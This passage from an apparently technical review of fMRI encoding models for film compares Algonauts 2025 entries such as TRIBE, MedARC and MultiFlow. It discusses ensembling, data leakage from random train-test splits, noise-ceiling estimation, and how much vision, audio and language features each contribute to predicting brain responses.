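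The control also lacks a term in MultiFlow's training objective that rewards correlation, the measure used for scoring. On season 6, the control scored 0.276, a version of flow matching without that term scored 0.297, and the full model scored 0.321. About half the gain therefore does not depend on the correlation term. The other half could come from that term or from the better starting point.

The spread of the predictions is useful in itself. Across 20 draws, the measured signal fell within the predicted ranges about as often as it should have. Part of the spread may reflect what the model has failed to learn, so Bui and colleagues do not claim that it measures how much a person's responses vary between viewings.

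### A comparison on the same features

Competition scores depend on the features and on averaging many models as well as on the map, so they don't isolate the map's effect. Bui and colleagues reduced this problem by retraining each published model once on features from their own set of ten networks, with the same films. The scores on *Friends* season 7 were as follows.

| Model | Map | Encoding score |
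|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Linear | 0.203 |
| TRIBE | Transformer | 0.267 |
| MultiFlow's control | Transformer | 0.269 |
| VIBE | Transformer | 0.298 |
| MedARC | Linear | 0.306 |
| MultiFlow, average of five draws | Transformer | 0.316 |

The ridge score is not part of the matched comparison. It agrees with the 0.20 that Gifford and colleagues reported for the official baseline, which used its own features, so the 0.10 gap between ridge regression and MedARC can't be attributed to the map alone. TRIBE's low score is also partly an artefact, because, as Bui and colleagues point out, its way of combining features was designed for three networks and probably works badly with ten.

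MedARC, a linear model, beat three of the four transformers. The fourth, MultiFlow, leads it by 0.011 overall and by 0.003 on the six out-of-distribution films. With a single random draw instead of five, the two tie at 0.306, but this understates MultiFlow, which does worse with one draw. All the reproduced models, including MedARC, kept the hyperparameters from their original releases, so retuning for the new features might let the linear model close the gap or a transformer widen it.

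### Nonlinear processing or a wider window?

This result seems to conflict with TRIBE's own test, in which removing the transformer lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.23. d'Ascoli and colleagues concluded that the transformer matters. But the transformer is also the only part of TRIBE that passes information between moments. Without it, the model predicts each brain image from the features at roughly the same moment, although the blood response peaks about five seconds later.

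Removing the temporal filter from MedARC's purely linear model lowered its score on *Friends* by 34 per cent. TRIBE lost 26 per cent without its transformer, but removing the transformer also removed the time window, which could explain the entire drop. A test of nonlinear processing would have to replace the transformer with a linear filter of the same length.

d'Ascoli and colleagues came closer to this with TRIBE v2. In every dataset, its transformer predicted brain responses significantly better than a linear model given the same features, but the linear model had the much shorter window described in the previous section.

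A short filter suits a linear baseline because each extra delay adds many weights to an ordinary ridge regression. In *LITcoder*, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) fitted ridge models to recordings of people listening to stories. Accuracy levelled off with a window of about 9 to 12 seconds in two datasets and with a shorter window in a third. Longer windows helped little or made the predictions worse, which they attribute to overfitting. MedARC avoided this by sharing its filters across parcels. The usual linear baseline may therefore predict less accurately than a transformer because it has too many weights to use a long window, not because the brain's response is a nonlinear function of the features.

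One plausible reason nonlinear processing adds so little here is that fMRI averages over many neurons and several seconds, which may smooth out nonlinear relations before the scanner records them. Nozari and colleagues found that linear models best describe how activity in different brain regions is related at rest. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, mention this averaging as a possible explanation, though they also cite evidence to the contrary.

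The other possible explanation is that the frozen networks have already done the nonlinear processing. Some of the networks that MedARC used, and some of the ten that Bui and colleagues compared, process picture and sound together. The original TRIBE combined three networks that each handle one modality, so its transformer had to model any interaction between, say, a line of dialogue and a facial expression. A nonlinear map may matter more in that setting. Training TRIBE and a linear model with an equally long window on the same three networks would test this.

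### Pooling participants

All these models learn from the four participants together. In TRIBE, training a separate model for each person lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.29. In MedARC's model, it lowered the score on *Friends* from 0.304 to 0.294 and on the nature documentary *Life* from 0.192 to 0.179. Because the participants watched the same films, pooling adds more noisy recordings of the response to each scene, but no new scenes. The extra recordings help to estimate the part of the map that people share.

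With only the shared output layer, MedARC's model scored 0.273 on *Friends*, so one map can predict all four people fairly well. With only the individual output layers it scored 0.302, compared with 0.304 with both. A shared output layer therefore adds little once everyone shares the same compression and filters.

Bui and colleagues also predicted responses in people whose brain data the model had never used. They trained MultiFlow on three participants and averaged their output layers to predict the fourth. The scores ranged from 0.239 to 0.251, which they describe as a shortfall of about a quarter against the 0.316 on season 7. Part of that shortfall comes from the test material, because the lower scores are averages over *Friends* season 6, *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, and the two films are harder to predict than *Friends*.

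TRIBE v2 was trained on 25 people from four datasets. To make predictions for people in general, d'Ascoli and colleagues added an output layer for an "unseen subject", which replaced the person-specific layer in a random 10 per cent of training cases. They then adapted the model to new people with at most an hour of recordings each. The adapted model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on each person. That comparison favours TRIBE v2 for reasons unrelated to its architecture, because the linear model was trained only on that person's recordings, an hour at most. The team also found that the linear baseline benefits from training on several people.

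### More hours of recording

d'Ascoli and colleagues plotted TRIBE's score against the amount of training data and saw a strong rise that had not levelled off. Scotti and Tripathy, looking at the same report, described the trend as "sub-linear and plateauing" and unlike the clean power laws found for language models. The TRIBE v2 team then reported a log-linear rise without any plateau.

These descriptions are less contradictory than they sound. A log-linear rise over $H$ hours has the form

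$$r(H) = a + b\log_2 H$$

so each doubling adds the same amount $b$. Going from 10 to 20 hours then helps as much as going from 40 to 80, but the second step costs four times as much scanning. On an ordinary axis such a curve flattens steadily, and on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line. The practical dispute is about whether the gain per doubling will hold, and it can't hold forever, because noise in the recordings limits any model's score.

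MedARC's results allow a rough estimate of $b$. Using only features from the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, the linear model scored 0.243 on season 6 after training on *Hidden Figures* and one season of *Friends*. It scored 0.275 after training on five seasons and two other films, roughly four times as much recording. The score therefore rose by about 0.015 per doubling of the training data. This estimate uses only two points, and the mix of films changed as well as the amount of data.

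The training set could also grow in variety as well as in hours. A sixth season of *Friends* adds fewer new situations than six unrelated films would. The published curves don't separate the amount of film from its variety, so they provide little evidence about what another 50 hours of different material would add.

### Averaging many models

Teams usually submit the average prediction of many models, called an ensemble. Suppose that each of $M$ models makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two models correlate at $\rho$. The error variance of their average is

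$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{M}$$

Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. If $\rho = 0.5$, averaging 20 models reduces the error variance to 52.5 per cent of its original value, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 50.05 per cent. The first 20 models give nearly all the benefit, so making the models more different helps more than training more of them. MedARC and TRIBE both varied training settings between models for this reason.

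Averaging the predictions of several models raises accuracy by about as much as the differences between architectures. Averaging the five best of 49 models for each parcel raised MedARC's score on the out-of-distribution films by 0.011 over its best single model, and averaging the best 20 would have raised it by another 0.003. *MIRAGE* (Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, 2026) reports a transformer that scored 0.310 on season 7 as a single model and 0.323 as an ensemble of 15. Scotti and Tripathy, who were members of the MedARC team, concluded that architecture hardly mattered in the Algonauts challenge and that ensembling decided the winner.

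They credit TRIBE's first place to its way of weighting 1,000 models separately for each parcel. If model $m$ has validation score $r_{m,v}$ in parcel $v$, its weight is

$$q_{m,v} = \frac{\exp(r_{m,v}/0.3)}{\sum_{k}\exp(r_{k,v}/0.3)}$$

With these numbers, a model that scores 0.35 in a parcel gets only 18 per cent more weight than one that scores 0.30. Models of the same kind seldom differ in score by more than 0.05, so the scheme is close to plain averaging. The variety among the 1,000 models may have contributed more to the accuracy than the weights did.

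### What a more powerful map costs

A researcher who wants the best possible prediction has no reason to restrict the map. Ivanova and colleagues make this point about models meant to stand in for experiments, and add that even raw pixels would do as features if the predictions were accurate enough. d'Ascoli and colleagues go further and hold that scientific insight is most legitimate when it comes from the model that predicts best.

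A flexible map is a problem when the score is used to draw conclusions about the frozen network. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of testing whether an early or a late layer of an image network better predicts a visual area. A sufficiently flexible map could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, so both would score alike and the comparison would be uninformative. The study by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, found this effect to some degree with film. V-JEPA 2's advantage over raw pixels was much smaller with the TRIBE v2 architecture than with a linear map.

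MIRAGE makes even more of the feature choice part of fitting the map. It takes features from 48 layers of one multimodal network and learns from the brain data how much to weight each layer from moment to moment. Gokce and colleagues can inspect those weights, but a high score no longer supports a claim about any particular layer, because the predictions come from a learned combination of all 48.

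A linear map reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Dupré la Tour and colleagues defend linear regression because it can use only information that the features represent explicitly. Ivanova and colleagues argue that whether a map is linear is a poor measure of what it can do. A linear map with tens of thousands of weights per voxel can exploit patterns that no neuron would use, while a simple nonlinear correction for the blood response adds little flexibility. Individual ridge weights are also hard to interpret, since the penalty spreads weight over correlated features.

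One proposal is to measure the complexity of the map directly. One measure is the number of free parameters, though it treats a linear and a nonlinear map of the same size as equally complex. Another is the length of the shortest description of the fitted map, which requires choosing a way to describe it. A third is the amount of data the map needs to reach a given accuracy. If two feature sets predict a region equally well, the one that needs the simpler map may be the better account of that region. The Algonauts ranking counts only accuracy, so it compares MedARC's small linear models with TRIBE's thousand transformers without considering their complexity.

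## Testing on unseen film, and the noise ceiling

An encoding score is hard to interpret on its own because it can be too high if some of the test recordings are nearly copies of recordings used for fitting, and because noise in the recordings keeps it well below 1 even for an excellent model. Researchers avoid the first problem by choosing the test film carefully. They allow for the noise by estimating a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on the same recordings.

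### How a random split leaks

Choosing test images at random from a film does not give a fair test, because consecutive images are nearly the same measurement. The scanner takes an image every 1.49 seconds. In that time the blood response and any slow drift in the signal barely change, and the same two actors are usually still talking in the same room. If a researcher randomly sets aside 200 of a film's 2,000 images for testing, about four in five test images will have both neighbours in the fitting set.

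A guess based on those two neighbours would be very good. If successive values of a voxel's signal correlate at $a$, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, the best such guess correlates with the true value at

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2a^2}{1+a^2}}$$

With $a = 0.8$ this is 0.88, for a guess that uses no information about the film.

An encoding model receives only film features at test time, but it can make the same guess indirectly because the features of neighbouring moments are also alike, as with TRIBE's overlapping video windows. A regression with thousands of features can learn which signal went with the features at image 740, then predict almost the same signal at image 741, where the features are almost the same. This works with any features that are similar at nearby moments and different at distant ones.

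The solution is to hold out a continuous stretch of film. In this example, the correlation falls to $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, ten images into that stretch, which is about 15 seconds from the nearest data used for fitting.

### Two critiques from language research

The best evidence of how much randomly drawn test data can distort results comes from studies of language. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues used such test data to compare 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a language model trained to predict the next word, did best and accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variance in one dataset. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised for predicting the next word.

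Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They focused on a dataset with one brain image per sentence, recorded as people read passages of three or four sentences. Nine people read 384 sentences in one experiment, and six people read 243 in the other.

The team built a rival to GPT2-XL that contained no language at all, the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM). It describes sentence $t$ by a list with one entry for every sentence $j$ in the experiment. Up to a scaling factor, the entries are

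$$x_j(t) = \begin{cases} e^{-(t-j)^2/2\sigma^2} & \text{if } t \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same passage}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Neighbouring sentences in a passage therefore have similar lists, while the lists for sentences from different passages have nothing in common. With random splits, OASM predicted the brain responses better than GPT2-XL in both experiments.

The team then measured how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL was also explained by OASM:

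$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{OASM}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right)\times 100\%$$

$R^2$ is the share of variance in the test data that a model explains. If GPT2-XL explains 10 per cent, OASM 12 per cent and the two together 14 per cent, then GPT2-XL adds only 2 of its 10 points to what OASM explains, so $\Omega$ is 80 per cent. The actual values of $\Omega$ were 81.5 and 62.7 per cent.

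Random splits also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Early and late layers did best with random splits, but middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so a researcher who used random splits to choose a layer would tend to pick one of the worst.

With whole passages held out, GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variance. Sentence length, position in the passage and word vectors that ignore context together accounted for 81 and 90 per cent of that. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that untrained language models predict brain responses surprisingly well, and had suggested that the architecture itself is brain-like. In the reanalysis, an untrained GPT2-XL added nothing to sentence length and position.

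The results were similar in the other two datasets. OASM accounted for 57 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, where the signal is less smooth than in fMRI. In fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, OASM's $R^2$ under random splits was about 100 times GPT2-XL's. When whole stories were held out, GPT2-XL predicted none of the 60 brain regions significantly better than a constant would.

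The same team ran a larger follow-up study, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025 as *Illusions of alignment*. They tested 45 models and three ways of reducing a model's activations to one list of numbers per brain image: keeping only those for the last word piece, averaging across word pieces, and summing across them. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that simpler features also explained.

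| Recordings | OASM, random splits | Simple features, whole passages, sentences or stories held out |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, passages | Over 80% | Over 85% (position, word rate, word vectors) |
| Electrodes, single sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% (position, word rate) |
| fMRI, stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% (position, word rate) |

Three of the 2021 findings did not hold when the test data were contiguous. Models that read only left to right no longer consistently beat models that also use later words. The ranking of models in one dataset no longer predicted their ranking in another. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted the next word better no longer predicted brain responses better.

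Even with a sound train-test split, results depended on how the researchers reduced the activations. In the passages dataset, left-to-right models significantly beat the others in 51 per cent of comparisons when the researchers kept only the last word piece, but in fewer than 10 per cent when they averaged or summed the pieces. One explanation is that the last piece of a sentence, always a full stop, is a natural place for a left-to-right model to gather the sentence's meaning.

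### How far the critiques reach

Some of the variance that OASM explains is probably linguistic, because sentences in the same passage also share a topic. OASM's success therefore does not prove that GPT2-XL's predictions had nothing to do with language. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets cannot separate the linguistic variance from the rest. The datasets are also small, which penalises large models more than simple ones.

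The results do not discredit encoding models in general, either. Hadidi and colleagues found random splits in only one of 28 language studies that used other datasets. In *Open reviews* (2025), a reviewer of the 2025 preprint agrees that random splits undermine the 2021 results but warns against extending that conclusion to the whole field. The reviewer notes that an fMRI study of about 100 people found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores. The reviewer also questions the choice of brain regions, because Schrimpf and colleagues selected regions that respond strongly to sentences in general, whereas an encoding model needs regions whose activity varies from one sentence to the next.

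The same mechanism applies to film, although the percentages do not. The sentences in the passages dataset began eight seconds apart, whereas fMRI images recorded during the film are 1.49 seconds apart, so neighbouring images should be even more alike. Binhuraib and colleagues found the same problem in continuous recordings of people listening to stories. Random splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones in both datasets they tested, and removing the images next to each boundary lowered the scores further.

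Film studies also have their own kinds of data leakage. Models such as TRIBE learn from several people who watched the same episodes. If one person's recording of an episode is in the fitting set and another's is in the test set, the shared part of the model can learn the response to that episode from the first person and use it to predict the second person's. d'Ascoli and colleagues avoided this by holding out the same videos for every participant. Each participant saw *Hidden Figures* and *Life* twice, so both viewings also need to be in the same set.

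Language features can also leak information across a boundary inside a film, because the context for the first test images includes dialogue from the fitting set. *Open reviews* lists resetting the context at the boundary among the stricter tests. Holding out whole films is a simpler way to prevent the leak.

Separating training film from test film does not remove the confounds that Hadidi and colleagues found in position and word rate. TRIBE's text features, for example, carry word rate as well as meaning. For position, Hadidi and colleagues cite Antonello and colleagues, who found a position-related signal in the first 100 seconds of stories and removed that stretch from their test data. Before a film study credits a language model with understanding the dialogue, it should therefore show how well the number of words per fMRI image and the time since the start of the run predict the same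 parcels.

Another check is to shift the film features in time relative to the brain recordings. Shifted features are as smooth as the originals but no longer match the film that the person was watching, so a high score for them signals a leak or a confound. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied controls of this kind to language models and electrical or magnetic recordings of brain activity. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a baseline of simple features, but none also beat the best of the stricter controls. Shifted features were among the controls that most often scored highest. The result shows that beating a simple baseline is too easy a test, but it does not show that film models would fail, because the recordings were not fMRI and several of the comparisons rested on few recordings.

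### From one film to another

The Algonauts 2025 challenge rules out these leaks because the organisers withheld the test recordings. The top five of its 263 teams scored as follows on the six out-of-distribution films.

| Team | Mean | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 0.2146 | 0.2381 | 0.2105 | 0.2377 | 0.1720 |
| VIBE | 0.2096 | 0.2353 | 0.2046 | 0.2268 | 0.1718 |
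| Eren and colleagues | 0.2094 | 0.2233 | 0.2072 | 0.2271 | 0.1798 |
| MedARC | 0.2085 | 0.2295 | 0.2003 | 0.2300 | 0.1743 |
| CVIU-UARK | 0.2055 | 0.2306 | 0.2010 | 0.2240 | 0.1662 |

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe their lead as substantial, because the gap between first and second place is larger than the gap between second and fifth. Scotti and Tripathy reply that the runner-up and their own MedARC team each had a better ensemble, scoring about 0.212, that missed the deadline. The people in the scanner matter far more than the team. TRIBE's scores for participants 1 and 5 differ by 0.066, about seven times the gap between first and fifth place.

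TRIBE's results for each film show how much a score depends on the test material.

| Film | Mean | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.3195 | 0.3419 | 0.3239 | 0.3346 | 0.2775 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2604 | 0.2765 | 0.2611 | 0.2431 | 0.2610 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.2449 | 0.2816 | 0.2507 | 0.2851 | 0.1623 |
| *Passe-Partout* | 0.2323 | 0.2763 | 0.2587 | 0.2370 | 0.1573 |
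| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.1924 | 0.2210 | 0.1606 | 0.2196 | 0.1686 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.1886 | 0.1483 | 0.2029 | 0.2331 | 0.1699 |
| Charlie Chaplin | 0.1686 | 0.2249 | 0.1289 | 0.2080 | 0.1128 |

TRIBE scores 18 per cent lower on *Pulp Fiction*, a live-action film full of conversation, than on *Friends*, and 47 per cent lower on the silent Chaplin film. Similarity to the fitting data explains only part of this ordering. *Planet Earth* has the second-lowest score, even though the team had fitted TRIBE to another nature documentary, *Life*.

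The ranking of participants also changes from film to film. Participant 1 has the highest score on *Friends* and the lowest on *Planet Earth*. Participant 5 matches participant 2 on *Pulp Fiction* but scores far lower on *Princess Mononoke*. Some of these differences are probably chance, because the six films together last only two hours, and some may reflect how attentively each person watched.

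The choice of features also affects accuracy. On the Chaplin film, MedARC's model without language features averaged 0.180 across the four participants, above TRIBE's 0.169. The competition website scored each film separately, so Torrico Villanueva and colleagues could later calculate that choosing their best submission for each film would have raised their overall score from 0.2085 to 0.2105. The rules permitted this, but the team concedes that it partly defeats the purpose of looking for one model that generalises. It also uses scores on the test films to choose the model, even though only the organisers have the recordings.

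A model may score lower on a new film because it learned something specific to *Friends*, or because the film evokes weaker or less consistent responses, which would lower every model's score. A silent film, for example, gives language areas little to respond to, but those parcels count as much in the average as any others. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues saw something similar on *Life*, which has a narrator but no human characters or storyline. Their scores there were weakest, relative to other films, in visual and frontoparietal areas. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to know the highest possible score on each film.

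### Working out the ceiling from repeated viewings

When someone watches the same film twice, the response that the film evokes should recur and the noise should not. Write the signal in a voxel during the two viewings as

$$y^{(1)}(t) = s(t) + \eta^{(1)}(t), \qquad y^{(2)}(t) = s(t) + \eta^{(2)}(t)$$

where $s$ is the recurring response and the $\eta$ terms are independent noise of equal variance. The correlation between the two viewings is then the share of the variance that comes from the response:

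$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2}$$

A perfect model would predict $s$ exactly. Its correlation with the recording of a single viewing would be

$$r_{\max}^{\text{single}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

Averaging the two viewings halves the variance of the noise, so the perfect model would correlate more strongly with the average:

$$r_{\max}^{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

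The expression under the second square root is the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to predict how reliable an average is from the correlation between its parts.

If a voxel's responses to two viewings correlate at 0.2, four-fifths of its variance is noise. The ceiling is 0.45 for a single viewing and 0.58 for the average of two. These ceilings are much higher than 0.2 because both viewings contain noise, whereas a perfect prediction contains none. Researchers usually divide a model's encoding score by the ceiling to get a normalised score, so a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0.56 with the single-viewing ceiling and 0.43 with the two-viewing ceiling.

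| | Single viewing | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Normalised score for a raw score of 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Share of explainable variance | 31% | 19% |

Both ceilings give the same normalised score if each is used with the matching kind of data. A model that scores 0.25 against a single viewing would score about 0.32 against the average, and both scores normalise to 0.56. Dividing a score for single viewings by the ceiling for an average gives a normalised score that is too low.

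### TRIBE's 54 per cent

d'Ascoli and colleagues took $\rho$ from the repeated viewings of *Hidden Figures* and *Life* and computed the ceiling as

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+1/\rho}}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\rho$ gives $\sqrt{2\rho/(1+\rho)}$, the ceiling for the average of two viewings. The TRIBE paper reports a mean correlation of 0.54 after dividing by this ceiling, and says that TRIBE therefore captures 54 per cent of the explainable variance.

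This last step is a mistake, because 0.54 is a ratio of correlations and the variance explained is the square of a correlation. The share of explainable variance is therefore $0.54^2$, or about 29 per cent. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) describe a related confusion, in which researchers treat the correlation between two halves of the data as the highest correlation a model can reach, although it is a limit on the variance explained. They credit van Bree and colleagues with pointing this out.

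The 29 per cent is right only if the team scored its predictions against averaged viewings, and the team's description of the encoding score mentions no averaging. If the 0.54 comes from scores against unaveraged viewings, the ceiling was too high and the normalised score is too low.

The size of the error can be estimated from the raw score of about 0.31 and the normalised score of 0.54, which imply a typical ceiling of about 0.57. That ceiling corresponds to a correlation between viewings of about 0.2, as in the worked example. The ceiling for a single viewing would be 0.45, the normalised score about 0.70 and the share of explainable variance about 49 per cent. This is close to the published 54 per cent only because two errors roughly cancel. The estimate is rough because the ratio of two averages is not the average of the parcels' ratios.

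*Hidden Figures* and *Life* may evoke more or less consistent responses than *Friends*, so their noise ceiling may be too high or too low for normalizing scores on *Friends*. For the same reason, the drop in score from *Friends* to Chaplin is hard to interpret firmly without a noise ceiling for each.

### Comparing ceilings on the same film

Torrico Villanueva and colleagues compared their film-based model with two ceilings on *Life*. One was the uncorrected correlation between responses to the two viewings. The model's accuracy exceeded this ceiling in most of the brain, except in the dorsal attention network, a set of regions that help direct attention, and in parts of early visual cortex that respond to the edge of the visual field.

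A model can beat the uncorrected correlation between viewings on average, so that correlation is not a true ceiling. If two viewings correlate at 0.2, for example, the real limit for predicting a single viewing is 0.45, so a model can score above 0.2. The team calls the uncorrected correlation a conservative lower bound, and regards the corrected ones as loose upper bounds at best.

The other ceiling came from the team's model that predicts each participant's responses from those of the other three. It outperformed the film-based model most in the dorsal attention network, so the viewers must share some activity there that the film-based model does not predict. Eye movements are one possible source, since viewers tend to look at the same things at the same moments, and features averaged over the whole picture contain little information about where those things are.

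Predicting one person's responses from other people's recordings misses any response specific to that person, which a model fitted to their own recordings could learn. The other people's recordings are also noisy, so they distort even the responses that everyone shares.

### How accurate the estimates are

Maier and colleagues worked out mathematically when the common estimators of the noise ceiling go wrong. They treat each recording as a weighted sum of underlying signals, driven by the film, plus noise. Most estimators come out too low when the weights differ between recordings, as they do between people and may do between a first and a second viewing.

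| Estimator | Procedure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected split-half | Correlate the averages of two halves of the viewings, then apply the Spearman–Brown formula | Accurate if the response is the same every time, otherwise too low |
| Across-trial variance | Measure the noise from differences between viewings and subtract it | Same as corrected split-half |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlate one viewing with the average of the others | Too low |
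| Trial-to-mean correlation | The same, with the viewing included in the average | Usually too high if responses are the same, but can be too low if they differ |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Fit a regression that predicts one viewing from the others | Too low in practice |

The first two estimate the ceiling for an average, and their error shrinks as the number of viewings grows. The other three estimate the ceiling for a single viewing. Researchers usually apply these three to viewings by different people, and in that case adding viewers doesn't remove the error in the two correlation methods.

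Maier and colleagues checked the predictions on simulated data, where they knew the true ceiling, and on three sets of real recordings, including fMRI from 16 people who watched a 48-minute episode of *Sherlock*. The estimates from real data rose and fell with the number of viewers much as the theory predicts. This agreement is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows the true ceiling for real recordings, and quite different ceilings could produce the same curves.

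In the simulated version of the *Sherlock* data, leave-one-out prediction levelled off well below the true ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues introduced this method and a formula for extrapolating it to an unlimited number of people. Maier and colleagues suggest that its low estimates may explain why language models so often score above their estimated ceiling. The 100 per cent reported for GPT2-XL may therefore have been too high for two reasons, because random splits raised the score and the method lowered the estimated ceiling.

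With only two viewings, as in the Courtois NeuroMod films, a change in the response between them matters a good deal. Suppose the ceiling for a single viewing is 0.45, as before, but the underlying responses to the two viewings correlate at only 0.8, perhaps because the viewer knows the plot the second time. The measured correlation between viewings falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the estimated ceiling falls to 0.40. A raw score of 0.25 would then normalise to 0.63 instead of 0.56, making the model look better than it is.

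Other errors push the estimate up. Sampling error can make the estimated signal variance negative in voxels that barely respond to the film. Researchers usually set these values to zero, which removes errors that are too low but keeps those that are too high. Noise common to both viewings also raises the ceiling, because it is included in the estimated signal variance. Slow drift, still present in the challenge data, is an obvious candidate. Jia describes a similar problem with splitting a single recording in two, since both halves can share slow fluctuations.

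Torrico Villanueva and colleagues are therefore right to call a corrected ceiling an upper bound if the main problem is shared noise, but the ceiling is a lower bound if the main problem is that the response changes between viewings. Two viewings of undetrended film data can have both problems, and the net direction of the error is unknown.

When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single normalised score. The bottom of the range is the raw score, which would be correct if the recordings contained no noise. The top is the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. In the worked example, a model with a raw score of 0.25 gets a range of 0.25 to 0.63. They add that this applies to predicting these particular recordings. For a claim about what brains have in common, only the part of the response shared by most people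 should count as signal, which would lower the ceiling.

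## Combining modalities and dividing the credit

Films present pictures, sound and words at once, and encoding models predict brain responses better with features from all three. Scotti and Tripathy note that every leading team in the Algonauts 2025 challenge combined vision, audio and language. Working out how much each contributes to the accuracy is much harder, because the three carry a lot of the same information.

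### The gains in TRIBE and MedARC

d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE on every kind of subset. Text with video was the best pair, at 0.30, well above the 0.22 to 0.25 of the single modalities, and all three together reached 0.31. Squaring these scores gives a rough idea of the overlap. Text and video account for about 9 per cent of the variance and all three for 9.6 per cent, so sound adds about 0.6 points, although its own score of 0.24 corresponds to nearly 6 per cent. Most of what the soundtrack predicts, the pictures and the transcript predict too. The calculation is only rough, because it squares rounded averages over 1,000 parcels.

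The team also compared the full model with the best single-modality model for each parcel. In the first participant, the full model scored up to 30 per cent higher in association areas, such as the prefrontal cortex and the area where the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes meet. In primary visual cortex it scored lower than the video-only model, probably because sound and dialogue carry little information about the edges and contrasts that drive this area, and so mostly give the model more ways to fit noise. With TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues found gains of up to 50 per cent around the same three-lobe junction and smaller gains in prefrontal cortex. These are the largest gains in any parcel, and typical gains are smaller.

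Torrico Villanueva and colleagues approached the question from the other side, removing one network at a time from MedARC's five.

| Network removed | *Friends* season 6 | *Hidden Figures* | *Life* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.252 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.290 | 0.243 | 0.181 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.298 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| InternVL3 | 0.300 | 0.251 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.301 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
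| Whisper | 0.303 | 0.253 | 0.192 |

Qwen2.5-Omni had the best score of the five networks on its own, 0.276 on *Friends*, yet removing it from the combination lowers the score by only 0.003. A network's score on its own includes what it shares with the others, while the drop from removing it reflects only what no other network supplies. Schad and colleagues saw the same with VIBE. Qwen2.5-Omni's features alone scored about 0.26 on season 7, but adding them to the other features brought no significant gain there and only a marginal one on the out-of-distribution films.

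Removing a network is not the same as removing a modality. Without Whisper, MedARC's model still receives the soundtrack through Qwen, and without V-JEPA 2 it still receives frames through two other networks. Removing Llama lowers accuracy the most, even though InternVL3 and Qwen also receive the dialogue. Llama processes the whole transcript, while the other two process only 20 seconds of film at a time, so its contribution may come from the long context rather than from the words themselves. Schad and colleagues rank the text features as the most important in VIBE, but these features reflect more than dialogue, because the language model also received a handwritten line about each clip, usually with the film's title, and an instruction to focus on emotional content.

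### A study in which language added nothing

Abdollahi, Mansouri Majoumerd and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain*, reached a different conclusion with the same *Friends* recordings. They used X-CLIP for the pictures, Whisper for the sound and BERT for the subtitles. In preliminary models, the BERT features did not significantly improve predictions, so the team left them out. They speculate that when people follow their native language, the continuous pictures and sound drive most of the brain activity, which makes the text redundant. They add that the limits of their models could also explain the result.

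The speculation fits these participants badly, since two of the four learned English as a second language. A better explanation is that the "audiovisual" features already contained a good deal of language, because X-CLIP learned to match videos with text and Whisper learned to transcribe speech. BERT therefore had to improve on features that already included language, which is a much harder test than adding words to pictures and sound.

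Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Llama improved MedARC's model even though that model also included Whisper and two networks that receive the transcript. The regression probably matters too. Abdollahi and colleagues fitted their linear model without a penalty on large weights and gave it ten delayed copies of each feature, so every 100 BERT components would have added 1,000 weights per parcel. They mention the risk of overfitting. A real contribution of about 0.01 could easily disappear in this model, which scored 0.21 on season 7, compared with about 0.32 for TRIBE and VIBE.

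The results are also closer than they look. Text with video was TRIBE's best pair, so sound with video can't have scored above 0.30, and adding text to it raised the score by at least about 0.01, a small gain on average. The transcript seems to help, but how much depends heavily on what the model already contains, and Abdollahi's null result is weak evidence that the brain makes little use of language during a film.

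### Faces and speech

A made-up case without noise shows why these gains are hard to interpret. Suppose a brain region responds only to speech. In the film, whoever is talking is usually on screen, so a feature for faces correlates at 0.8 with a feature for speech. The speech feature then has an encoding score of 1, and the face feature scores 0.8, although the region does not respond to faces. A researcher who tested only the face feature would conclude that this was a face area.

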